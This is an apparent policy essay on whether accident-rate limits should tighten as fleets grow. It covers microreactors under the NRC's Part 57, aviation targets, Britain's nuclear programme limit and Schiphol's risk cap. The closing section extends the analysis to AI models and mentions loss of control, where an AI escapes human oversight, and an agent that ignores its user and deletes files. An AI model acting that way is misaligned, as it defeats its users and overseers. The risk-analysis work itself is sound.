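| Reactors | CDF of each | Average gap between accidents | Chance of at least one in 30 years | Release per accident (large reactor = 1) | Expected release per year (large reactor = 1) |
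|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 MW | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.03% | 1 | 1 |
| 200 of 5 MW | 1 in 100,000 | 500 years | 6% | 1/200 | 1 |
| 200 of 5 MW | 1 in 20 million | 100,000 years | 0.03% | 1/200 | 1/200 |

To keep the number of accidents constant, each small reactor would have to be 200 times safer, with an accident probability of 1 in 20 million (5 × 10⁻⁸) per year. Nobody could confirm that from experience, because by the rule of three it would take 60 million reactor-years without an accident, or 300,000 years for 200 reactors.

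But if the target stays at 1 in 100,000, accidents would become frequent in a very large fleet. In the extreme case, 60,000 microreactors would average one core damage accident every 20 months, while 300 large reactors with the same total power would average one every 333 years.

The assumption that release is proportional to power is only roughly right. It holds for short-lived substances such as iodine-131, which decay almost as fast as the reactor makes them. Caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and causes much of the lasting contamination after an accident, builds up for as long as the fuel stays in use. A large reactor typically replaces a third of its fuel every 18 months, so at the end of a cycle its fuel has been in use for about three years on average. A microreactor that ran for ten years on one load of fuel would end up with about three times as much caesium per megawatt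 as the large reactor.

The harm also depends on how much of this material escapes and how many people live nearby. The NRC thinks many small designs won't need a traditional containment building, because their fuel and slow heating make a large release unlikely. If the fuel did fail, a larger fraction of the material might escape than from a large reactor with an intact containment. A reactor in a town would expose more people than one in open country. But a small release is less likely to give anyone the very high dose that kills quickly, so 200 small accidents would probably cause fewer prompt deaths than one large accident with the same total release.

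### Four ways to write the limit

A regulator could apply the 1 in 100,000 figure to each reactor, each site, a fixed amount of electricity or the whole fleet. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs all year produces 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so a limit based on electricity would allow one accident per 876 billion megawatt-hours. The next table gives the CDF each option would require of a single reactor.

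| Limit applies to | One large reactor | 200 small reactors on one site | 200 small reactors on 200 sites | 2,000 small reactors on 2,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reactor | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each megawatt-hour | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 20 million |
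| The whole fleet | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200 million |

A site limit protects the neighbours but does not cap the national total, and a company can avoid the stricter figure by spreading its reactors over more sites. EUROCONTROL warned of a similar trick in air traffic management.

A limit per megawatt-hour treats large and small reactors equally, and it suits the NRC's goal of comparing nuclear power with other ways to make electricity. It works badly for some microreactors, such as a backup reactor at a military base, which might generate little electricity in a year but still contain a full load of fuel. A limit per megawatt-hour also allows more accidents as nuclear output grows.

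Only a fleet limit keeps total risk constant as more reactors are built, but it is the hardest limit to administer. Regulators license reactors long before they know how many will be built. Existing reactors are expensive to improve, so most of the tightening would apply to later ones. Lundberg made similar objections to fleet-based limits for individual aircraft types.

All four versions become easier to meet if they limit the expected release instead of the number of accidents. If release is proportional to power, each "1 in 20 million" in the table becomes 1 in 100,000, and the "1 in 200 million" becomes 1 in a million. Designers already aim for figures like these.

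### Several reactors on one site

In papers on modular reactors written between 2003 and 2005, NRC staff asked whether to judge each reactor separately or to consider integrated risk, the combined risk from all the reactors on a site. The Fukushima accident later made the question urgent. After reactor 3 melted down, hydrogen from its building flowed through shared ducts and exploded in reactor 4's building. But two other reactors on the site avoided damage because they shared the only emergency generator that still worked.

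Multiplying one module's risk by the number of modules does not account for accidents like this. Suppose a site has six modules, each with a CDF of 1 in a million, and a tenth of that risk comes from events such as earthquakes that would damage all six at once.

| | Modules fail independently | A tenth of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of an accident on the site | 1 in 167,000 | 1 in 182,000 |
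| Chance per year that all six suffer core damage | 1 in 10³⁶ | 1 in 10 million |

Shared causes mean the site has accidents slightly less often, because some of them happen together, but they also make a release six times as large a realistic possibility. A site limit therefore needs to cover the size of the combined release as well as the number of accidents.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets site limits of this kind. Under its Safety Assessment Principles, accidents at a site should give any person outside it less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the objective is 1 in a million. The yearly chance of an accident that would eventually kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 for the whole site, and the objective is 1 in 10 million. A single microreactor might be too small to cause such an accident, but a group of them might cause one if they failed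 together.

The NRC's proposed Part 57 leaves the number of reactors on a site to the applicant. The NRC says the applicant must analyse and specify limits on the number and arrangement of reactors, describe any shared equipment, and check whether building, running or dismantling one reactor could endanger another. Each reactor may contain up to 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium. Eight reactors at that limit would hold 80 tons, more than the 71 tons in one of the large reactors the NRC used for comparison.

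### Smaller releases, more often

Developers of advanced reactors can use a frequency–consequence curve, which permits small releases more often than large ones. The most important American version is in NEI 18-04, guidance that the Nuclear Energy Institute issued in 2019. The NRC endorsed it with clarifications in 2020, according to its *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactors*.

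An analyst lists the possible accident sequences and estimates how often each would happen. For each sequence, the analyst also calculates the dose that a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. The analyst then plots each sequence on a graph of frequency against dose, where it must fall below a line through these points:

| Dose at the boundary | Highest frequency per plant-year | Frequency multiplied by dose |
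|---|---|---|
| 1 rem | 1 in 100 | 0.01 rem a year |
| 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0025 rem a year |
| 750 rem | 1 in 2 million | 0.0004 rem a year |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose. An American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, and 750 rem would usually be fatal. The permitted frequency falls faster than the dose rises, so the curve is stricter on large accidents than a limit based only on expected harm would be.

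The same feature makes the curve a poor limit for a fleet. The curve allows one large plant to have a 25-rem accident once in 10,000 years. If 25 small plants replace it, the curve allows each to have a 1-rem accident once in 100 years. Together, the small plants would have an accident every four years on average, and the expected dose, summed over all site boundaries, would be 100 times as high.

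NEI 18-04 covers plants with several modules. It expresses frequencies per plant-year, so an analyst has to include event sequences that involve more than one module. The plant's total risk must also stay within the NRC's health objectives for people living nearby. But the method does not add up the risk from different plants.

### The NRC's rules for reactors in series

Part 57 moves further away from frequency limits. Besides the 10-ton fuel limit, a reactor must meet a dose limit of 1 rem to the most exposed member of the public in a severe accident. Neither requirement sets a core damage frequency or depends on how many reactors there are.

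The health objectives would allow accidents with a dose that small to happen often. A common rule of thumb, based on the linear no-threshold model, is that 1 rem adds about 1 in 2,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The NRC's cancer objective allows a plant to add about 1 in 500,000 a year. Even the most exposed neighbour would stay within that allowance if a 1-rem accident happened once in 250 years. With 1,000 reactors on separate sites, that would be four accidents a year. Accidents should be much rarer than this, since Part 57 also requires passive cooling and a core whose power falls as it heats up. But the calculation shows that limiting each person's risk does little to limit the total number of accidents.

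Applicants can calculate the dose in two ways. The maximum hypothetical accident assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however improbable. The maximum credible accident leaves out assumptions that the applicant can show to be unrealistic, which may allow a smaller site. The NRC accepts that two identical reactors could have different site boundaries because their owners chose different methods. The credible-accident method relies on analysts having identified the worst credible accident, so it shares some of the weaknesses of a calculated core damage frequency.

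The fuel limit guards against such mistakes because it restricts both the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown and the material available for release. The large water-cooled reactors that the NRC examined hold 71 to 154 tons, and one large molten salt design holds about 43. The other designs it examined hold at most 9.3 tons. In comments published by the NRC, members of the US Nuclear Industry Council called a limit on nuclear material unnecessary because it does not measure a reactor's risk. The NRC has also asked whether a limit based on heat would work better. Mass is a crude measure, but an inspector can check it much more easily than an accident frequency.

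One application could cover any number of essentially identical reactors, at named sites or across large areas. The NRC expects to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months, and a reactor could start running within days of its site being chosen. Gavrilas had estimated about seven months for repeat licences under the older rules. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the Commission also agreed to let its staff approve standard operating programmes once, together with the design.

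The rules would also make it easier to put reactors near people. Developers plan to design reactors for the range of conditions found at most American sites, so each site would need less investigation. Part 57 would not require an emergency planning zone, the area where authorities prepare for prompt protective action. Owners would still have to plan with local emergency services and report the current and projected population. The NRC cites research reactors, some in densely populated areas, as a precedent.

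**Factory fuelling and transport.** *Micro-Reactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations* (Dorman, 2024) gave the commissioners options for loading fuel and testing reactors at a factory. The commissioners decided that a fuelled reactor is not "in operation" while built-in features prevent a chain reaction (Herrera, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). A report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL, 2025) also distinguishes the hazards of a reactor under construction in a factory from those of a working power plant.

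Transporting a reactor after use is a different problem, because the fuel has become highly radioactive. Utility Dive reported that Christopher Hanson, a former NRC commissioner, made this point at a 2025 meeting. Part 57 would let applicants use a risk assessment if their reactors could not meet the existing transport tests. The NRC also asked whether transportable microreactors should have different limits on radiation during shipping, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. If 1,000 reactors each returned to a factory every ten years, there would be 100 shipments of used fuel a year, and a CDF does not include the risk from those shipments.

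Owners could also run reactors remotely or let them operate autonomously, and the NRC asked for public comments on both. It does not expect to station a full-time inspector at each reactor.

The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final version of Part 57. In late October the NRC finalised a different rule, on the use of government test data. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes this rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order.

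### One error in a thousand identical reactors

Suppose 1,000 reactors each have a calculated core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in a million per year. If the calculation is right, together they will average one core damage accident every 1,000 years. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that an error in a design raises its true CDF to 1 in 1,000 per year. The effect on the fleet depends on whether the reactors share a design.

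| Fleet of 1,000 reactors | Expected accidents in ten years | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No design errors | 0.01 | 1% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 different designs | 0.11 | 10% | 1 in 8 million |
| One design, never corrected | 0.11 | 2% | 1 in 100 |
| One design, corrected everywhere after the first accident | 0.02 | 2% | Practically zero |

If 1,000 reactors all have different designs, about ten will contain a design error. If they share a single design, there is a 99% chance that none of them has the error and a 1% chance that all of them do, in which case the fleet averages an accident a year. The expected number of accidents is the same for both fleets, but an analyst who treated the identical reactors as independent would think a run of five accidents almost impossible.

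Series production also lets operators apply one correction to every reactor. If the operator of an identical fleet shuts it down after the first accident and fixes the error, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.11 to 0.02. The same response barely helps the mixed fleet, because the other faulty designs have different errors. So an identical fleet can be safer, provided faults appear one at a time and operators respond quickly.

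That condition fails if one event triggers the error in every reactor at once. A software fault might appear in all of them on the same date, or an attacker might reach many of them through a shared control centre. Operators would then have no chance to learn from one accident before the others happened. Remote operation makes this kind of failure more plausible, which is a reason to keep each reactor's shutdown and cooling systems independent of any outside connection.

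Part 57 would strengthen both effects. Under certain conditions, owners of factory-built reactors could adopt a change that the NRC had approved for the manufacturer without applying for their own licence amendments. This would speed up repairs but also spread any faulty modification. Applicants could also ask for "generic finality", under which the NRC would treat questions settled for one reactor as settled for later reactors of the same design. This would save work, but later licence reviews would be less likely to catch an error that the first one missed.

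Correcting a fault across a whole fleet can greatly reduce its output. In late 2021 the French utility EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant, then took other reactors out of service for checks and repairs. Partly for this reason, French nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than 30 years. A thousand 5-megawatt reactors would supply only as much power as five large ones, but if one of them were a remote town's only source of power, the reactor's owner and regulator would have a strong reason to put off a shutdown.

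### Does a small release make a fleet limit unnecessary?

Supporters of Part 57 think the strictness of regulation should depend on the consequences of a possible accident. *Part 57*, from the research group Breakthrough Institute, welcomes the proposal as a test of whether the NRC can match its requirements to actual risk. The group's *Part 57 Should Be Built for High-Volume Licensing* asks the NRC to make high-volume licensing the rule's central purpose, with requirements that remain workable for large numbers of reactors. On this view, if no accident can seriously harm anyone outside the site, a national limit on accidents would add cost and prevent little harm.

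This argument is good as long as accidents stay within the dose limit. Most of the remaining danger comes from accidents that exceed it, either because several reactors fail together or because analysts overlooked something. The number of identical reactors also matters most in these accidents.

The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia opposed the proposal in *Comments of Attorneys General* (June 2026). They object to mass-producing largely untested designs and to letting applicants choose their own definitions, design standards and quality assurance programmes. They want explicit safety requirements for each type of fuel and reactor. Such requirements would make design errors less likely but would still apply to one reactor at a time.

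Other critics focus on the combined effects of many reactors. The University of Illinois' *Illinois researchers flag environmental review risks in DOE advanced reactor proposal* concerns a separate plan by the US Department of Energy to exempt some advanced reactors from detailed environmental review. The researchers found that the department relied on past projects with one reactor on one site. Several reactors, on one site or many, could add to water use, waste heat and the demands on emergency services. Emergency services are the clearest case for a regional limit, because one county may have to prepare for reactors at several sites.

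The strongest case for a limit of 1 in 20 million per reactor is that the public may react to the number of accidents, however small each one is. Otherwise the limit is hard to justify, because it would treat a release 200 times smaller as equally bad, and nobody could confirm that a reactor met it. It would be better to combine a strict dose limit for each accident, a site limit that includes simultaneous failures, and a fleet limit on the expected release. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per reactor could then be enough for a few hundred microreactors, but it would need to tighten as their combined power grew.

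None of these limits would protect a fleet from an undiscovered design error, so a regulator would also need to control how quickly a new design spreads. Part 57 includes a modest control of this kind, which would let a company start building before it had a construction permit only if a reactor of the same design was already operating. A regulator could go further and allow only ten reactors of a design for the first five years. Ten reactors with the 1 in 1,000 error would still have a 95% chance of no core damage in that time. But if the error caused 100 lesser incidents for every accident, the ten reactors would average five such incidents, enough to prompt an investigation before the factory had made a thousand more reactors.

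## Is a constant number of accidents the right aim?

The right aim depends on the industry. A regulator has good reason to keep the yearly number of accidents constant when one accident can halt work across the industry, or when the people at risk gain little from the activity. In other cases, an industry that doubles in size and keeps each unit as safe as before may reasonably have twice as many accidents, because it also does about twice as much good.

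### Why hold the total?

A death is equally bad whichever company causes it, so a new airline is not entitled to an allowance of deaths on top of those that existing airlines cause.

This is a good reason to prevent deaths, but it doesn't show that last year's number is the right target. If 20 deaths a year are bad, a regulator should look for affordable ways to prevent them even when traffic is flat. If traffic grows, the best affordable result might be 15 deaths a year or 30.

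Public trust, Lundberg's main concern, is a more specific reason. People tend to react more strongly to one event that kills many people than to the same number of separate deaths. The British Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) attributes this partly to the disruption large accidents cause and the questions they raise about who is accountable.

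The evidence from airlines is weaker than Lundberg assumed. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) cites research that found that crashes had little long-term effect on consumers' choices. After a crash, an average-sized jet airline temporarily lost demand worth about $40 million, or 15% of one month's revenue. But crashes were rare when the researchers collected these figures, so the figures are poor evidence of how people would react to a crash every week.

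Nuclear power is more vulnerable because one accident can lead a country to shut down its other reactors. Within about 14 months of the Fukushima accident, Japan had taken all its remaining reactors out of service, although none of them had melted down. The more reactors a country has, the more it loses from such a shutdown.

### Why let it rise?

If a thousand flights are worth their risk, another thousand with the same risk are usually worth it too. Each passenger faces the same danger as before, and more people get where they want to go. If a country's population doubles and driving habits stay the same, it will have about twice as many road deaths, even though each person's risk is about the same.

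The baseline year is also arbitrary. Airliners had 75 fatal accidents in 1972 and 12 in 2025, so a no-increase objective with a 1972 baseline would allow about six times as many accidents as one with a 2025 baseline.

Strict rules can also push people towards more dangerous alternatives. Moses and Savage point out that people often drive when safer public transport is available, which suggests that they trade safety against cost and convenience. As an invented example, suppose people make 100 million trips a year by air, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of death, and driving the same route carries a 1 in 1 million chance. About 10 of the travellers die each year. A new rule then halves the risk of flying but raises fares. If more than about 5% of the passengers drive instead, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents.

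With the same figures, an improvement can count as a failure under a limit on aviation deaths alone. If 10 million trips move from road to air, aviation deaths rise by one a year, but road deaths fall by ten. Similarly, if strict limits make nuclear power so expensive that a country burns more coal, the extra air pollution may kill more people than the nuclear accidents would have.

Some travellers might even choose a slightly riskier flight if it were much cheaper. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, small commuter airlines replaced large jets on some quieter routes. Their passengers faced more than three times the risk of death per boarding, but had better fares and more frequent flights. Moses and Savage argue that such a change can leave people better off overall. They also accept that passengers cannot easily tell how safe an airline is, which lets some airlines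 skimp on safety. People can accept a risk in exchange for a lower fare only if they know about the risk, so this argument holds only if a regulator sets a minimum safety standard.

### A simple cost model

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real industry. N units each have an accident rate of r a year, and each accident does harm worth D in money, so the expected harm is N × r × D a year. The model also assumes that halving the accident rate always doubles the cost of safety.

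Suppose every unit needs its own safety equipment and staff, at a cost of b/r a year. Then:

total cost = N × b/r + N × r × D

N multiplies both terms, so it makes no difference to which rate is cheapest. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives:

r = √(b/D)

At this rate, the industry spends as much on safety as it expects to lose in accidents. The rate stays the same as the industry grows, so the number of accidents rises in proportion to N.

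Now suppose that safety comes from a better design, which the developer pays for once and every unit shares. Spread over the years the design is in use, it costs a/r a year in total:

total cost = a/r + N × r × D

The cheapest rate is now:

r = √(a/(DN))

The number of accidents is N times this rate, or √(aN/D). If the number of units quadruples, the cheapest rate halves and the number of accidents doubles.

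Harm per accident, D, may also grow with the industry. If any accident leads a government to shut every reactor for a year, D is roughly proportional to the number of reactors, N. The table below applies the model to the first section's example of growth from 400 to 1,000 reactors. It assumes the cheapest rate for 400 reactors was 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years, or one every 25 years on average.

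| How the industry pays for safety | Harm per accident | Cheapest rate for 1,000 reactors | Average gap between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each reactor | Fixed | 1 in 10,000 | 10 years |
| For each reactor | Proportional to fleet size | 1 in 15,800 | 16 years |
| Once, for the design | Fixed | 1 in 15,800 | 16 years |
| Once, for the design | Proportional to fleet size | 1 in 25,000 | 25 years |

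Only the last row keeps the total constant. In this model, growth alone can justify a stricter rate, but not one strict enough to stop accidents from increasing. Preventing an increase requires either a cap or harm that rises much faster than the number of accidents. If total harm rose with the square of the expected number of accidents, the number that minimizes cost would still grow by 84% with costs for each reactor and by 36% with a one-off cost.

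Holding the total number of accidents constant can be expensive. If an accident does $100 billion of harm and the industry pays for safety reactor by reactor, safety and expected accidents together cost at least $20 billion a year for 1,000 reactors. Keeping to one accident in 25 years raises this to $29 billion. If safety is instead a one-off design cost, the minimum is $12.6 billion. Tightening the rate to A/N to hold the total constant then costs $14 billion, the same as leaving the rate at 1 in 10,000 as the industry grows.

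If safety measures have to be paid for on every unit, the cheapest accident rate doesn't depend on N, whatever the measures cost. If they are paid for only once, how the cheapest rate changes with N depends on how quickly the cost rises as the rate falls. If each tenfold cut in the rate cost the same amount, the cheapest rate would be proportional to 1/N, and the total number of accidents would stay constant as N grew. Adding backup systems to a design would come close to this if the backups always failed independently. But a single cause can disable several backups at once, so each further cut tends to cost more than the one before.

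Most industries have both kinds of cost, so their cheapest rate is √((b + a/N)/D). This rate falls quickly at first as the industry grows, because the design cost is spread over more units, and then levels off near √(b/D).

### ASTER's search for the best target

In 2000 and 2001 the European Commission funded ASTER, a project to work out how to set the best safety targets for aviation as a whole. The Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory (NLR) led it, and EUROCONTROL was a partner. NLR's *Aviation Safety Targets for Effective Regulation* describes the aim as giving each part of the system its own target, so that money went where it would prevent the most harm. EUROCONTROL's equal cuts for every kind of accident could not direct money in this way.

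The team built a diagram of 49 linked causes and conditions, from crew fatigue to engine failure, and estimated how likely each one was given the state of those that affected it. They needed more than 500 probabilities and had to assume some of them for lack of data. They could then remove one cause and see how far the accident rate fell. The largest drop, about 20%, came from having crews always handle the aircraft according to procedures, which would offset only a 25% increase in flights.

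The team needed a value for D to compare benefits with costs. It identified damage to aircraft, deaths and injuries, and loss of reputation as the largest costs of an accident. Loss of reputation is partly offset for society, because passengers who avoid one airline may fly with another. This weakens the commercial case for holding the total number of accidents constant, except when people stop flying.

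The team valued deaths by how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying, expressed per life saved. The proposed values ranged from €0.65 million in Estonia to €2.64 million in Luxembourg, at 1998 prices. In the model above, if deaths were the only harm and safety cost the same everywhere, the accident rate with the lowest total cost would be half as high in Luxembourg as in Estonia. But the same aircraft may fly over both countries, and NLR recognised that separate national targets are much harder to apply in aviation than in nuclear power.

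The project tested its method on wake turbulence, the spinning air behind a large aircraft that can upset a smaller one. It compared detection equipment at airports, detectors on board, new landing procedures, and devices on the wing that suppress the turbulence. A landing procedure costs little more to develop when more aircraft use it, but a suppression device has to go on every wing, so the procedure becomes better value as traffic grows.

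ASTER did not produce a best accident rate for Europe. An analyst using its handbook starts with a target, estimates the current level of safety, and looks for the cheapest way to close the gap, so the analyst still has to choose the target on other grounds. The team concluded that no single process for setting targets is best in all situations, and that the most important stakeholders should find the process acceptable. CORDIS's *Aviation Safety Targets for Effective Regulation*, the EU's summary of the project, suggests developing the method for a much narrower purpose, as a tool for airline maintenance departments that have to decide on optional modifications.

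### Britain's limit for a whole nuclear programme

British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means they must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines this duty with fixed limits. A large industrial plant should expose no member of the public to an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and the benchmark for a new nuclear station is 1 in 100,000. HSE does not expect operators to spend more once the risk is below about 1 in a million.

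In the cost model, ALARP works like a multiplier on D. If operators had to spend up to ten times the value of the harm they prevented (an illustrative figure), the rate would fall by a factor of about 3.2. This would mean fewer accidents at any given industry size, but where every unit has its own safety costs, the number would still grow in proportion to N.

HSE also considered the total. In 1986, a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor had recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, for society as well as for individuals. HSE compared nuclear power with two large hazards that Britain had little choice but to accept. The yearly chance of a tide overtopping the Thames Barrier had to be below 1 in 1,000. After improvements at the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island, the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE thought society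 might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, because there was some choice about whether to accept it.

In 1988 HSE concluded that a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable if it had one "considerable accident" in 10,000 years. Because this limit applies to the whole fleet, each reactor in a fleet of 20 could have a considerable accident once in 200,000 years on average, and each in a fleet of 50 once in 500,000. Energy Secretary Cecil Parkinson told Parliament that the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, thought the proposed risk levels should be tolerable for the present and proposed programme of pressurised water reactors, provided that strict regulation continued (Hansard, 1988). The commission therefore approved these risk levels for a programme of roughly known size, not for unlimited growth.

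In its 1992 revision, HSE replaced the fleet limit with a limit on the risk of a major accident at each plant. It still thought there was "some maximum to the number of reactors that could be tolerated" but found it difficult or impossible to say what it was. Nobody knew how safe future designs would be. Competing companies would propose stations one at a time, and each decision would have to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against alternatives such as fossil fuels.

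These objections are mostly practical and don't refute the reason for having a fleet limit. HSE itself pointed out that any plant in a programme could cause the accident, so the risk from all the plants together is what matters. It estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely as Canvey Island to kill some hundreds of people. A regulator could update such an estimate with each new application, even without a fixed maximum. A national total would still leave out part of the danger, because an accident at some French reactors could affect southern England.

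Later British licensing also assessed one design at a time. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compares the EPR's risks with HSE's targets for workers and the public, to support the argument that the design's risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

### Schiphol's cap on risk to its neighbours

The Netherlands went further and legally capped the total risk that aircraft at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport may impose on people on the ground. Aircraft accidents kill far fewer people on the ground than on board (about 35 a year worldwide around 2000, compared with 1,500), but in 1992 a cargo jet had crashed into blocks of flats in Amsterdam's Bijlmer district.

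The government's first attempt, a 1995 planning decision, set a "standstill" objective that conditions around the airport should be no worse than in 1990 once a fifth runway had opened. According to the transport ministry's final evaluation, *Eindevaluatie PKB Schiphol en Omgeving* (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, 2003), if aircraft caused more risk, the authorities would enlarge the safety zones around the runways and demolish more homes until the total returned to its old level. The decision set no limit on the risk from the flights themselves, so the airport could grow as long as enough homes were removed.

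The planning decision also limited Schiphol to 44 million passengers a year until 2015. Traffic grew from 16.5 million passengers in 1990 to 34.5 million in 1998, already well above the 27 million the government had forecast for 2003. The ministry decided to limit the harm instead of the number of passengers. In February 2003, new legislation replaced the planning decision, dropped the passenger limit and fixed the demolition zones.

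A yearly cap on total risk weight replaced it. The bill's explanatory memorandum, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, describes a simplified formula with three inputs: the number of take-offs and landings, the average chance of an accident, and the average weight of the aircraft. Weight matters because a heavier aircraft can damage a larger area. If the formula multiplies the three, 25% more flights would require a 20% cut in the average accident chance or the average weight to keep the total the same. This is the A/N rule with an allowance for the size of each accident.

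The cap had legal force. If the airport exceeded it, regardless of who was at fault, an inspector had to order measures to bring the risk back down. The government expected these measures to restrict the airport's capacity. Every later decree had to protect neighbours at least as well as the first one, the *Luchthavenverkeerbesluit Schiphol* (Staatsblad, 2002).

But the cap gave the airport little reason to become safer. The formula took the chance of an accident from historical statistics, so better training or maintenance at Schiphol would not lower it. The airport and its airlines could stay under the cap mainly by running fewer flights or using lighter aircraft. The government admitted that the system offered "hardly" any incentive to reduce risk further, and commissioned a model of accident causes so that real improvements would lower the calculated risk.

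Parliament went further in 2001, adopting an amendment by the Labour politician Van Gijzel that required a limit on group risk, the chance that one crash kills many people on the ground. Group risk was not to exceed its 1990 level and was supposed to be measured with the new model of accident causes. In a later debate, Labour said the purpose was to limit the chance of another Bijlmer disaster (Tweede Kamer).

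In 2004, the government asked to drop this requirement. In Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2004), ministers explained that nobody could calculate the 1990 level because the model and some of the data for that year were missing. The model of causes also left out where people lived, which largely determines group risk. The population around the airport had grown by more than 10% since 1990, so part of the rise in the total had nothing to do with aircraft. Labour suspected that the government was using the model as an excuse because it could not meet the standstill. Ministers had conceded that returning to the 1990 level was very unlikely. The Socialist Party insisted that residents had a right to a government that kept its promises.

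The Netherlands later tried to limit noise by capping Schiphol at 478,000 flights a year, but the Council of State, its highest administrative court, struck the cap down. ch-aviation's *Dutch Council of State strikes down Schiphol flight cap* reports that the court objected because some aircraft are noisier than others, so the number of flights alone does not determine the total noise. The 2008 decree stayed in force, with its cap on total risk weight but no overall limit on flights.

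Schiphol's experience suggests that a cap on total risk can work, at least when a regulator can calculate that risk from a few numbers the airport already records. It also shows the danger of choosing a baseline year before there is a way to measure that year's risk, which is why the group risk standstill failed.

### Where supporters and opponents disagree

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the risk. An airline passenger accepts a small risk in return for the journey, and other people's flights add little to that risk. For a household under Schiphol's flight path, every extra flight adds to its own risk, whether or not anyone in the house ever flies. Growth therefore raises each neighbour's risk as well as the total, and a cap protects each of them. New reactors on distant sites are an intermediate case, because they expose new neighbours to risk without increasing the risk to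 existing ones.

Whether the industry pays for safety once or for every unit is an empirical question, and the answer varies by measure. A regulator that wants to cite growth as a reason for a stricter target should therefore ask which measures would meet the target and how their cost depends on the number of units.

At recent accident rates, ten airline accidents do roughly ten times as much harm as one, since most crashes have had little lasting effect on demand. Harm from nuclear accidents is much less proportional to their number, because one accident can close dozens of undamaged reactors. This makes MIT's call for no increase in serious reactor accidents easier to defend on economic grounds than the same aim for air traffic. Yet European aviation regulators wrote that aim into their targets, while the main nuclear regulators have set limits per reactor or per site.

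## How does the risk from an AI model grow with its use?

If every use of an AI model carries its own small chance of disaster, risk grows with use, much as the number of air accidents grows with the number of flights. If the danger is a hidden flaw in the model, heavy use soon triggers it, and the chance of disaster then depends mainly on how many different models are in service. Real models probably carry both kinds of risk, and researchers cannot yet measure either for the worst outcomes.

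Someone might use a model to help build a biological or chemical weapon, or to carry out a large cyberattack. An AI system might also escape human control in a way that is extremely hard or impossible to reverse, which researchers call loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks such events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). The term also covers mild cases, which a limit meant for catastrophes should not count. For example, an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, might ignore its user and delete some files.

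### What corresponds to a flight?

A query is the closest match to a flight. An agent-hour, one agent working for one hour, is more like a flight hour. Unlike a count of queries, a count of agent-hours distinguishes a one-line answer from a twelve-hour task. A model resembles a type of aircraft, and each updated version resembles a modified type. A regulator could also count training runs (the large computations that produce new models) or developer-years (one company operating for one year).

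What "tightening" means depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a country accepts a 1% chance of a severe AI accident each year and divides that risk equally among the units. The unit counts below are invented.

| Unit | Number per year | Limit per unit | Number after growth | New limit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 365 billion | 1 in 37 trillion | 730 billion | 1 in 73 trillion |
| Agent-hour | 10 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 100 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |
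| Version | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Model | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 30 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Developer | 5 | 1 in 500 | 5 | 1 in 500 |

The same growth makes the limit ten times stricter per agent-hour, twice as strict per query and no stricter per developer.

Each unit also misses some of the risk. With a fixed limit per model, total risk rises with the number of models, as Lundberg warned for aircraft types. A limit per training run covers flaws that a model learns in training, but not those that later updates introduce. A limit per developer covers everything a company does, including work on models it never releases, but the total allowed risk rises with each new company.

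Any count of failures also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the chance of failure per query, for each of three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful answers. A broader one adds cases in which the model should have refused but didn't, and the broadest also adds gibberish.

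### A small chance on every use

Let p be the chance that one use causes a severe accident, and n the number of uses in a year. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one accident is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²) and a billion uses a day, n is 365 billion and the chance is about 31% a year. At two billion uses a day, it is 52%. These volumes are realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people send language models billions of queries every day.

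As with flights and reactors, p has to halve when use doubles if the expected number of accidents is to stay level.

### A flaw that use brings out

Now suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw with probability q. If it has the flaw, each use triggers an accident with probability p, and if it doesn't, no amount of use will. The chance of at least one accident is:

q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

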